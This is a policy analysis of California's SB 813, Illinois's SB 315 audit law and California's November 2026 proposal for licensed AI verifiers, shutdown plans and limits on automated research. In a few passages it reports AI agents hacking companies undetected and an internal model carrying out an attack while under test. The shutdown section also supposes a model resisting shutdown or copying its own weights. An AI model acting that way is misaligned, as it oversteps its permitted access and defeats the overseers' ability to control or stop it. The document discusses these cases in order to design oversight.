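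California legislators had written stronger clauses before. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, the audit requirement that the legislature cut from SB 53 would have given auditors any materials reasonably necessary for their work. Early drafts of SB 813 required a verifier, when applying, to explain how it would ensure that developers told it about incidents and the risks they had detected, and how it would ensure that developers protected whistleblowers. A rewrite in June 2026 removed both requirements. Anthropic's policy proposal from the same month, which the committee quotes, would give evaluators an unredacted copy of a developer's latest risk report, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to their questions.

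The agency could refuse to designate IVOs that rely on a public interface alone, and suspend those that reach broad conclusions without seeing the relevant records. If every IVO had to insist on the same access, a developer could not look for one that asked for less. This is probably the most useful thing the agency could do with its existing powers, but because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that disliked the access rules could still choose not to hire an IVO at all.

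### How the bill shrank

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. In March, McNerney replaced the entire text with a version of Fathom's model, in which the private certifiers were called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs). The text then changed many times. The main versions compare as follows.

| | Spring 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | Enacted |
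|---|---|---|---|---|
| State body in charge | Attorney General | New commission in the Government Operations Agency | New seven-member commission in the Business and Consumer Services Agency | Government Operations Agency |
| Private body's job | Certify AI models and applications | Certify AI models and applications | Assess whether AI systems go well beyond the legal minimum | Assess risks; no certificate |
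| Source of standards | The private body's own plan, which the state could reject but not modify | The private body's own plan, which the state could reject but not modify | The commission, in two tiers | The private body's proposed methods, with standards that working groups help to identify |
| Disclosure by developers | The private body's plan had to provide for it | The private body's plan had to provide for it | No provision | No provision |
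| Effect in court | A defence to liability, later a presumption of reasonable care | None | Relevant but not conclusive | Relevant but not conclusive |

In the first of these versions, a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that an MRO had certified its product, unless the developer had harmed someone intentionally. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee called this an "immunity shield". They also described Fathom, the bill's sponsor, as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", which would have put it in the market that the bill created. The committee approved the bill 10–0 at the end of April 2025, with amendments that reduced the defence to a rebuttable presumption. In May, the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back.

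At this stage, Fathom and 21 individuals supported the bill. Its opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people suing businesses.

McNerney dropped the presumption in January 2026. The Senate's analysis of that version gives no reason, but likely reasons are that the presumption would have made the consumer attorneys' cases harder to win and that budget staff had warned it might add to the courts' costs. Without it, the bill passed the Appropriations Committee on 22 January and the full Senate on 27 January, by 31 votes to 7.

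Despite the change, the Senate's list of opponents that month still included the Chamber, the consumer attorneys, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Children's Advocacy Institute. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives". The criticism was fair, since the presumption had been the main incentive for developers to take part.

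The July 2026 version gave the state the largest role. A seven-person commission would write two tiers of standards. "Minimum compliance standards" would test whether an AI system and the company's controls met California law, and "advanced safety standards" would test whether the system substantially exceeded that minimum. IVOs, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "super-auditors", would apply the advanced tier.

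This version attracted much wider support, including from the Little Hoover Commission (a state oversight body), the Omidyar Network, Oakland Privacy, the Alliance for Secure AI and several children's groups. Encode, an AI advocacy group, would support it only if the Legislature could appoint some of the commissioners, and McNerney agreed to two such appointments. TechNet opposed the bill because a Californian definition of exceeding the minimum would add to a patchwork of state rules. The Chamber argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The objection was reasonable, and the committee's staff suggested working groups as one answer.

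In August the commission and both tiers disappeared. The Senate's summary of the amendments does not explain why, but the final version meets several objections that officials and business groups had raised over the summer:

- **Cost.** Staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the commission to have ongoing costs, probably in the tens of millions of dollars.
- **A new agency.** The Business and Consumer Services Agency, which would have housed the commission, had existed only since 1 July.
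- **Overlap.** The Department of Technology warned that the commission might contradict recommendations that the department itself has to make under SB 53.
- **Expertise.** The enacted law relies on working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The final version also gives the work to the agency that already contains the Department of Technology, which should make contradictory advice easier to avoid. Cost and overlap seem the most likely reasons for dropping the commission, though none of this proves it.

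By the final vote, the Senate's analysis in CalMatters listed only Anthropic, Encode and Fathom in support and only the Business Software Alliance in opposition. Anthropic gave up very little by supporting the bill, since the act imposes no duties on developers. But in its letter, Anthropic also argued that more work was needed to ensure that the law requires developers to have safeguards and that outside experts evaluate them.

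The Business Software Alliance called a Californian scheme premature and wanted the state to build on national and international standards. Similar arguments had already been holding up mandatory audits. Like SB 53, a 2025 law on companion chatbots lost its audit requirement before passage. That year the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups wrote, in a letter against a related bill, that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", with neither standards for audits nor a framework for auditors' conduct. SB 813 was meant to supply some of what was missing, but the Chamber and TechNet objected to that as well. Their position is consistent if they want national standards first, but if those standards never arrive, the two objections together would postpone mandatory audits indefinitely.

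### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote a related bill, AB 1405, which legislative staff described in spring 2025 as a way for people to report misconduct by AI auditors. In 2026, McNerney and Bauer-Kahan announced that they were working together, and she planned to amend her bill to create a register of independent AI auditors.

Registration and designation do different jobs. A register shows who is in the business of auditing AI, and can give the public somewhere to complain about them. Designation is a judgement that an organisation is good at assessing risk. In the July version of SB 813, the two bills fitted together like this:

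1. AB 1405 would list the auditors.
2. The commission under SB 813 would write the standards for their audits, and procedures for suspending an auditor's registration.
3. The best auditors could become IVOs and apply the advanced standards.

Before the August amendments, SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 became law, and in early July AB 1405 was still in the Senate Appropriations Committee. The amendments removed this condition, and SB 813 now works without a register.

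The separation weakened the state's power to discipline auditors. The July version would have let the state discipline every registered AI auditor, whereas the enacted rules on suspension apply only to IVOs. SB 813 does not stop an auditor that loses its designation, or never seeks one, from auditing developers. Those audits could still count as relevant evidence in court if they followed an identified standard.

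### The timetable

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the application rules, the criteria and the suspension procedures. A later executive order brought this work forward and led to the recommendations behind California's November proposal.

An IVO's first annual report is due no sooner than twelve months after its designation, so under the original deadline the Legislature might not have seen one until 2029. The act also appropriates no money for the agency's work. The drafts of 2025 and January 2026 would have let the state charge IVOs and applicants fees to cover its costs, but the enacted version does not.

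## Illinois's 2026 law: a required annual audit

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year but gives the auditors no official status. California's SB 813 gives verifiers official status but lets developers choose whether to use them. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. This slightly overstates the requirement, because the auditor checks whether the company follows certain rules and doesn't have to test any models.

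### Which companies, and from when

The enacted text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* borrows most of its definitions from California's SB 53. The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, using SB 53's thresholds of more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models are currently that large, with analysts projecting about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It reads the act as covering any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the company is based. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that towns and counties cannot add their own rules, because the act reserves this field to the state.

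The duties take effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security ("the agency") and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours (California allows 15 days), and comply with new whistleblower protections. The safety framework and audit requirements take effect on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days to hire its first auditor.

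After that it must hire an auditor every year. But the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports might not appear until 2029.

A developer may follow a federal law instead of the Illinois one if the agency has designated the federal law as equivalent. The agency can do this only if the federal law also requires independent audits, so a disclosure requirement alone would not qualify. The federal audits would have to cover incident reporting, even though the Illinois audit does not.

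### What the auditor must decide

The auditor reports on "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the act. Section 10 contains the rules on the safety framework, the reports that accompany new models, the summaries of internal risks normally sent to the state every three months, and false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. The law firm Cooley summarises the requirement as an audit of compliance with the whole act, which is broader than the text.

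The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models that its own staff use. The company must then follow the framework. The auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied". That phrase also appeared in the audit clause California cut from SB 53, and neither text defines it.

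| Question | Must the auditor answer it? |
|---|---|
| Has the company published a framework on all ten subjects? | Yes |
| Did it do what the framework promises? | Yes |
| Are the framework's thresholds and safeguards strict enough? | No |
| Is a particular model safe to release? | No |
| Did the company report critical safety incidents on time? | No |
| Did it make false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk? | Yes, because Section 10 forbids them |

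The audit comes closest to judging safety when it checks the rule on false claims. Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, while its own tests show that it does. Even if the company had followed its framework, an auditor who had read the test results would have to say that the company had broken Section 10. The act excuses reasonable statements that a company makes in good faith.

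The auditor must also assess in detail the company's "internal controls", including whether it has empowered the senior people responsible for the framework. DLA Piper points out that the act does not define "internal controls". Audits could therefore range from describing an organisation chart to checking whether the head of safety has ever delayed a release.

### Who may perform the audit

The act refers to a "third party" and never uses the term IVO. Its only other term is "lead auditor", for the person who signs the report. Nobody licenses, designates or registers these third parties, and the developer chooses one without needing the agency's approval.

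The bill's rules for auditors were even looser at first. According to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee on 13 May that he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. Amendments the following week clarified the qualifications. The enacted version requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's results.

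To qualify, Curran's neighbour would now need to have hired some AI safety experts. An accounting firm that had contracted with a few researchers could also qualify.

The conflict rules still permit much that evaluators object to. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might not count as a "financial interest" that would bar Accenture from auditing the company. The act allows an auditor to sell other services to the developer it audits, and to earn any share of its income from one client. It also does not require developers to change auditors after a set number of years. A developer that dislikes one auditor's report can hire another the following year, much as Scholl feared developers would under Fathom's model.

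### What the developer must open

Unlike SB 813, which gives a verifier no access, Illinois's law requires that the auditor get "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The act specifies no other materials, so what an auditor can demand depends on what it has to check.

Internal plans and risk assessments clearly qualify, since the auditor needs them to tell whether the company followed its framework. Records about unreleased models should qualify too, because the framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. Incident logs qualify only in part. The framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and an auditor can hardly check this without seeing some records. But the act defines such incidents as narrowly as California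 does, so a company could argue that the auditor has no right to see records of its near misses.

It is less clear that the auditor can use the company's models or interview its staff, because "materials" suggests documents and data. An auditor needs to see the results of a company's biological tests to confirm that the company ran them, but it does not obviously need to run tests of its own. The act does not mention interviews. A company might therefore comply while refusing to let the auditor question its staff or use its models. The act names nobody to settle disagreements about what is reasonably necessary. The auditor can at least disclose the limits of its access, because its report must describe "the nature of the information reviewed".

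Employees who talk to an auditor may have better protection than they would in California. The act's main whistleblower section, like SB 53's, covers reports to officials and to certain people inside the company. But SB 315 also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid employers from retaliating against anyone who discloses a violation of the new law in good faith. The amendment does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so on a plain reading it would cover an engineer who told an auditor that the company had broken its framework, but not one who explained how an unreleased model worked or described a danger that the law permits.

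The developer may impose security rules on the auditor to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can allow files to be read only on its premises, restrict note-taking, and forbid the auditor to copy or keep anything. Requiring sensitive files to be read on site is a sensible precaution, but tight limits on notes are harder to justify, because an auditor would have trouble writing a detailed report on thousands of pages from memory, or defending it a year later. The act's only limit on these restrictions is the auditor's right to see what it needs.

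### Who sees the report

The report must contain:

- a description of whether the company has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance
- the assessment of internal controls
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages such conflicts
- the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed
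- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The auditor gives the report to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. It may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep the complete report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

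The act gives the auditor no right to contest a redaction or publish its own version. METR has better terms at Anthropic, where it can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

State officials are in much the same position as the public. The act entitles them to request a copy of the report "with redactions", and DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly lets any state body see the complete report. The drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some complete reports, because the act exempts those reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests when officials hold them. Until officials obtain the complete report, they will have to trust the company's description of what it removed. This is a poor arrangement for biological or cyber risks, because the details too dangerous to publish may be the ones a regulator most needs.

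### Penalties

The Attorney General can ask a court for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include making a forbidden false statement and failing to have the audit done, publish a required document, file a required incident report, or follow the company's own framework. Nobody else can sue under the act.

A bad audit result carries no penalty in itself and does not stop the company from releasing a model, but it can give the Attorney General evidence that the company broke its framework. Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege before the audit starts. This is ordinary legal advice, but a company that claimed privilege too broadly could leave its auditor with few documents to review.

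The act does not list refusing an auditor access as a violation. The Attorney General could argue that an audit done without the necessary materials does not meet the act's requirements, but would first have to find out about the refusal. Auditors face no penalty under the act for careless work, and they have no licence that could be revoked.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $3 million is 0.6%. A developer that skipped its first audit would risk a penalty of at most $1 million, which is about the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues put on an audit of moderate depth, though the bad publicity would probably cost it more.

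### Support and opposition

The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 in May, and the House passed it unanimously. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour.

OpenAI called the law "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Mondaq, and on the day of the House vote it published a governance framework designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI hopes similar state laws will add up to a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". Its position had changed quickly. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the approach of a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, and that a spokesperson said this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm. ClawdBytes (2026), a secondary source, describes that bill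 as a shield against liability for catastrophes, and reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane later called the company's blanket support an oversight.

Anthropic also helped to shape SB 315. It asked, among others, for the May amendments, which included protection for confidential information and a delay from 2027 to 2028. Both companies already publish frameworks and work with outside evaluators, so the audit would require less new work from them than from a rival that does neither.

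Secure AI Project, a safety group, supported the bill. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, complained in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that AI companies "grade their own homework", and said an auditor would check whether they keep their safety commitments. He also testified that three leading developers had found, in their own evaluations, that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

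Most of the opposition came from trade groups, which argued that nobody was ready to do the audits. TechNet's Ninia Linero told the committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, Capitol News Illinois reported. NetChoice objected to "undefined audits" by "non-existent auditors" in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026). In its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Pritzker to have the state first study whether credible auditors exist, as Virginia had decided to do.

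Critics have a point that "generally accepted auditing standards" has a definite meaning in finance but no recognised equivalent in frontier AI. However, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) considers the argument weak, because the industry has until 2028 to prepare and the audit only checks a company against its own framework. A legal duty also creates demand for auditors, and few firms would have a reason to become qualified if every state waited for qualified auditors to appear. NetChoice weakened its case by also attacking a ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk, neither of which is in the enacted text.

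The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected to the cost. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, said start-ups with few or no lawyers would have to spend their capital on compliance. But a start-up would need an audit only if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million a year. Kudon's point that this threshold would cover more companies as the industry grew was stronger.

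### A first audit year

Halden, an imaginary developer, has trained a model above the computing threshold and earned $620 million in 2027. It becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028 and must have a published framework from that day. In its framework, Halden promises, among other things, to give its biology testers at least four weeks with every new model before release, to log everyone who gets access to its model weights, and to consult outside experts on its risk assessments "where appropriate".

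Halden has until 31 March to hire an auditor. It asks three firms for quotes and picks the one that offers to finish by autumn.

The auditor spends the summer at Halden's offices, reading on company laptops. It gets the test results, the access log, the minutes of release meetings and the summaries Halden has sent to the state. It also asks to run its own biological tests on the newest model. Halden refuses, saying the auditor only needs to know whether Halden ran the tests it had promised.

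The auditor finds that Halden released two models during the period and gave its testers nine days with the second. The access log is complete. Halden consulted no outside experts, because its managers never thought it appropriate.

The auditor delivers its report on 1 October. The auditor concludes that Halden has substantially complied, with one material deviation, and recommends that Halden wait until the testers have finished before announcing release dates. It cannot fault Halden over the outside experts. It also states that it did not test any model. By 31 October, Halden publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which omits the details of the biological tests for reasons of public safety.

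The Attorney General could now sue Halden for breaking its own framework and seek up to $1 million, about 0.16% of its revenue. Halden could avoid this next year by giving its testers the promised four weeks. It could instead amend the framework to promise "sufficient time" and publish a justification within 30 days, and it would then probably get a clean report even if it gave testers nine days again with the next model.

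### Passing with a weak framework

Because the audit measures a company against its own promises, a company can improve its results by promising less. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says several developers' frameworks already rely on commitments too vague for an auditor to check. The penalties add to the incentive to be vague, because a vague promise is much less likely than a precise one to expose the company to a $1 million claim.

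The act requires a framework to address all ten subjects, so a developer cannot leave out internal use or the theft of weights. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each one. For example, it must define the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but it could set that point so high that no model would reach it for years.

The duty to justify changes should discourage companies from weakening their published frameworks. The largest developers have had public frameworks under SB 53 since 2026, so customers and journalists could see any weakening. But the duty does not address frameworks that were weak from the start, and the act does not say how good the justification has to be. Under the ban on misleading statements, a company can keep a weak framework but cannot tell the public that it manages catastrophic risk rigorously if its own records show otherwise.

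An auditor that thought Halden's thresholds were absurd would have no duty to say so, because the recommendations in its report only have to concern compliance. The act doesn't forbid the auditor from criticising the thresholds, but a firm that wants to be rehired next year has little reason to do it.

The agency cannot reject a framework or raise its standards, but from 2029 it can recommend changes to the law in an annual report. The NYU centre suggests that the agency also publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, and wants other states to set substantive standards for the frameworks. The centre acknowledges that safety benchmarks remain contested, which is a fair reason for Illinois not to have written its own. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that he wonders whether such laws will lead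 to stronger ones or let modest standards "get locked in as the long-term norm".

When a framework is vague, what the public learns from an audit will depend on how much the auditor chooses to describe. If Halden's auditor reported that the company had consulted no outside experts, readers could judge the policy for themselves.

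## California's November 2026 proposal for mandatory oversight

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended a stricter system than Illinois's, which audits developers against their own promises. Under the proposal, the state would write minimum safety standards for frontier developers, and licensed IVOs would continuously check compliance. The recommendations, published in the 85-page report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, are not binding unless the Legislature turns them into law.

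### The September order

Governor Newsom commissioned the report on 18 September, nine days after he signed SB 813. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. Newsom gave the agency until 16 November to advise on whether several changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work. They included:

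- a duty on every large frontier developer to embed designated IVOs on site, for periodic audits and evaluations
- independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers have to file
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would keep checking
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents, to cover losses of control like those of 2026

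The kill switch came from a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

On the second item, the order suggested that verification follow standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". Private verifiers would then have decided which standards were adequate, so a developer that could choose its verifier would in effect have chosen its own standard. The agency instead gave that decision to the state.

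The order also brought the deadline for SB 813's IVO criteria forward to 1 May 2027. It sped up work on the register of AI auditors under AB 1405, which Newsom had also signed.

### Hadfield's part in the report

The agency consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who has advised the US AI Safety Institute; and Gillian Hadfield, who devised the regulatory markets model with Jack Clark.

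Hadfield's role matters when judging the report's support for IVOs, because some of that support comes from the person who designed the model. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Fathom's Andrew Freedman called the report a "full-throated endorsement of IVOs" and congratulated her by name. The report is closer to her original design than to Fathom's voluntary version, because every large developer would have to accept a verifier. But it leaves open whether developers could choose their verifier, and without that choice little would remain of the market that she and Clark proposed.

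Newsom released the report in Washington on 18 November and offered it as a template for federal rules. The Los Angeles Times article *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes him as a likely 2028 presidential contender and reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI that week over the Hugging Face attack.

### How verification would work

The clearest account of the details comes from Rob Wiblin, who supports the plan and discussed it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. His account, the governor's summary and press reports together describe the following system:

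1. The state sets baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. It would refer to national and international standards in doing so, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.
2. The state licenses IVOs, which turn the standards into testing procedures.
3. The IVOs assess each developer throughout training, development and deployment.
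4. They report their findings to state regulators without redactions, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes.
5. The developer has to prove that it complies. If it cannot, Wiblin says, a court can make proof of compliance a condition of any further model development.
6. The state can revoke the licence of an IVO that loses its independence or technical expertise.

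In the summary, the governor promises standards for "all AI companies", but Wiblin and UA.News describe duties for large frontier developers. The agency would also widen that group to include companies that spend heavily on AI research, whatever their revenue. AVERI, the audit institute that Miles Brundage founded, welcomed this recommendation. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold exempts a well-funded laboratory that has trained a very powerful model but not yet sold much.

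The proposal is stricter than existing law on nearly every point except the choice of verifier, which it leaves open.

| | California law at the end of 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer accept an outside verifier? | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes, on a continuing basis |
| Who sets the standard? | The developer | The developer | The state |
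| Who may verify? | Anyone; the state can designate IVOs | A third party with relevant experience | Licensed IVOs |
| What can the verifier see? | Whatever the developer allows | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The models, people and information it needs |
| What does the state receive? | The developer's own reports | A redacted audit report | Unredacted findings |
| Who chooses the verifier? | The developer | The developer | Undecided; the state might |
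| What can follow a failure? | A penalty of up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Orders to correct the fault; a court could stop further development |

Halden, the imaginary developer in Illinois, gave its biology testers only nine days with a new model, and could have avoided trouble the following year by loosening its framework. California's proposal would make that harder because the framework would no longer be the standard. Suppose the state required developers to test every new model thoroughly for biological dangers before their own staff used it, and Halden's IVO interpreted this as twenty working days of testing with the safeguards off. The IVO would run or observe the tests and tell the state that Halden had stopped after nine days, and its report would include the biological details. Halden would then have to prove that nine days had been enough.

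The events of 2026 also support checking models during development rather than at release. An internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack while OpenAI was testing it, so an IVO that checked only finished products would not have examined the model before the attack.

### Access and the burden of proof

UA.News describes the access as "sufficient", which sounds as vague as Illinois's "reasonably necessary". But the burden of proof would make refusing access much riskier for developers. In Illinois, the state may never learn that a developer withheld its incident log from the auditor. Under California's proposal, the IVO could report the refusal to the regulator, and the developer would have to prove its compliance without the log. This would be much like the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

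Whether the burden is fair depends on how the state writes the standards. A developer can prove that it ran a certain test for twenty days and fixed what it found, but it can't prove that its model will never help anyone make a weapon. If the standards required that guarantee, a court that applied them strictly would have to stop every frontier developer. If they required only proof of testing and fixes, developers could comply fully and still miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for. The state will probably have to rely mostly on proof of testing and fixes, and update the tests often.

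Unredacted reports would solve a problem that Illinois left open, because officials could read the details that are too dangerous to publish. But the government would then hold those details, and they could leak or become evidence in a lawsuit. Companies might respond by telling their staff to say less to the IVO.

CalMatters reports that the agency also wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This would help people who work on safety without being employees. SB 53 does not cover conversations with IVOs, so the Legislature would also have to protect those.

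### Turning standards into tests

Dividing the work between the state and the IVOs is attractive because officials decide what matters and specialists who follow the research work out how to test for it. The tests could also change every few months without a new regulation.

It also gives IVOs a new way to be lenient. Three IVOs might interpret the same standard as requiring twenty, ten and five days of testing. If Halden could choose among them, it would have good reason to pick the one requiring five, and the most lenient interpretation would in practice become the state's minimum. Keller Scholl made this objection to Fathom's model, and state standards only reduce the problem. The state could approve each IVO's tests in advance or repeat a sample of them, but either would require expert officials.

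The agency seems aware of the danger, since the Los Angeles Times reports that one of its concerns was that auditors should assess risk accurately and not engage in regulatory theatre. It could also build on existing draft standards. Wiblin says the report approvingly cites the work of Guidelight AI Standards, which he thinks has done the best job of drafting standards of this kind.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

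Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on law and AI, noted in the Governor of California's collection of comments that the agency left this to the Legislature, which he took as an encouraging sign. CalMatters reports that lawmakers could consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies would no longer hire their own.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from evaluators. In October, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the work continues. A mandate alone would not remove that pressure, because each IVO would still want Halden to pick it. If the state assigned IVOs instead, an IVO could write a harsh report without losing its next job.

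An IVO that got all its work from one state agency would still have a reason to please that agency. It might soften a report that embarrassed the agency, or write a harsher one about a company the governor disliked. Bonta's lawsuit shows why companies would worry. If one part of the state government was suing OpenAI while another picked its verifier, OpenAI could easily claim that the choice was hostile, even if it was not. Published rules for assignment would help, especially if a developer could reject an IVO for a stated conflict of interest or security problem but not just for being strict.

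Purely random assignment would also waste expertise, since SecureBio knows biology while METR has more experience with agents that act on their own. A sensible system would match IVOs to risks and rotate them among developers, but there are so few evaluators that each risk might have only one or two.

Who would pay for verification is also unsettled. CalMatters also reports a recommendation for a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud for AI work. This implies that the companies would pay for verification. They could pay without choosing the verifier, but the state would then need to set or cap the fees, because an IVO could charge what it liked if its clients couldn't go elsewhere.

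The surcharge would probably not raise much. If twelve developers each paid $5 million a year and the state added 10%, CalCompute would get $6 million a year. The money could arguably go instead to the agencies that would license and supervise the IVOs. Wiblin regards funding those agencies as a priority.

### Shutdown plans and automated research

Two of the report's best-known recommendations would give IVOs extra work. The first, the kill switch, would require every large developer to have a tested plan for shutting its models down, which an IVO would check. Wiblin says developers would have to look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as a model resisting it, a model copying its own weights elsewhere, or outsiders getting hold of the controls. The state could order a shutdown if the danger was imminent and the company was not acting.

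Under the proposal, an IVO's report that a model had got out of control might lead the state to switch off a product that earns billions. A developer would therefore have far more reason to pressure the person writing the report, which strengthens the argument for state assignment.

The second recommendation concerns AI systems that do the research for their own successors. Developers would report quarterly how much computing power they devote to automated research, and the state could cap the share if the risk became too high. The agency does not recommend a cap yet, according to *Newsom* on the campaign site AI Special Session, which wants one immediately. AVERI agrees with the report that monitoring progress towards self-improving AI should be the first priority for IVOs.

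An IVO would be useful here because the figures are easy to manipulate. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research so that companies cannot avoid a limit by relabelling their work. A company could also leave a training run out of its figures, and methods for detecting hidden runs are still immature, so the state would be starting IVOs on one of their hardest jobs.

### The Carnegie report

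On 10 November, eight days before Newsom released the state's report, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a more cautious one, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Its title comes from the motto of the 2025 California report, and it is meant to guide the state in carrying out SB 53.

The paper starts from an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that government bodies can check. The paper focuses on choices the state faces under that law, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

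Like the Government Operations Agency, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They write that SB 53 should not be the state's final law on the subject. The two reports differ mainly over who decides what is safe enough. SB 53 lets the developer decide and others check, while the agency would have the state set a minimum level of safety now.

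Recent events favour the agency on this point. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by the autumn the public had learned of several losses of control, but not through the law's narrowly defined incident reports. Another year of the same disclosures would probably have settled little. The risk of locking in bad rules, raised in the Carnegie paper, is a good reason to let the agency revise the standards quickly, which the Legislature could allow by keeping the technical details out of the statute.

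Three people connected with the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who did his part of the work while at Carnegie, is now at Anthropic, where CalMatters identifies him as chief global affairs officer. Co-author Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which the agency consulted on its own report. Dean Ball, who served on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. The Carnegie report discloses all three moves, and they do not show that anyone slanted the findings. But Cuéllar was involved in both the Carnegie report and Anthropic's reaction to the state's report, so the two should not count as independent opinions.

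### Supporters and objections

The governor's office published a page of praise for the plan, which shows who supports it and why, but not the overall balance of opinion. AVERI supports the combination of state standards and independent verification. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, which also backed the Illinois law, praised the mandatory embedded evaluators and the state's power to require corrective action. Freedman wants states and the federal government to "mandate that IVOs measure and address risk", which completes Fathom's move away from the voluntary model for catastrophic risks. AVERI and Fathom were both founded to promote outside verification, and the plan would increase demand for it.

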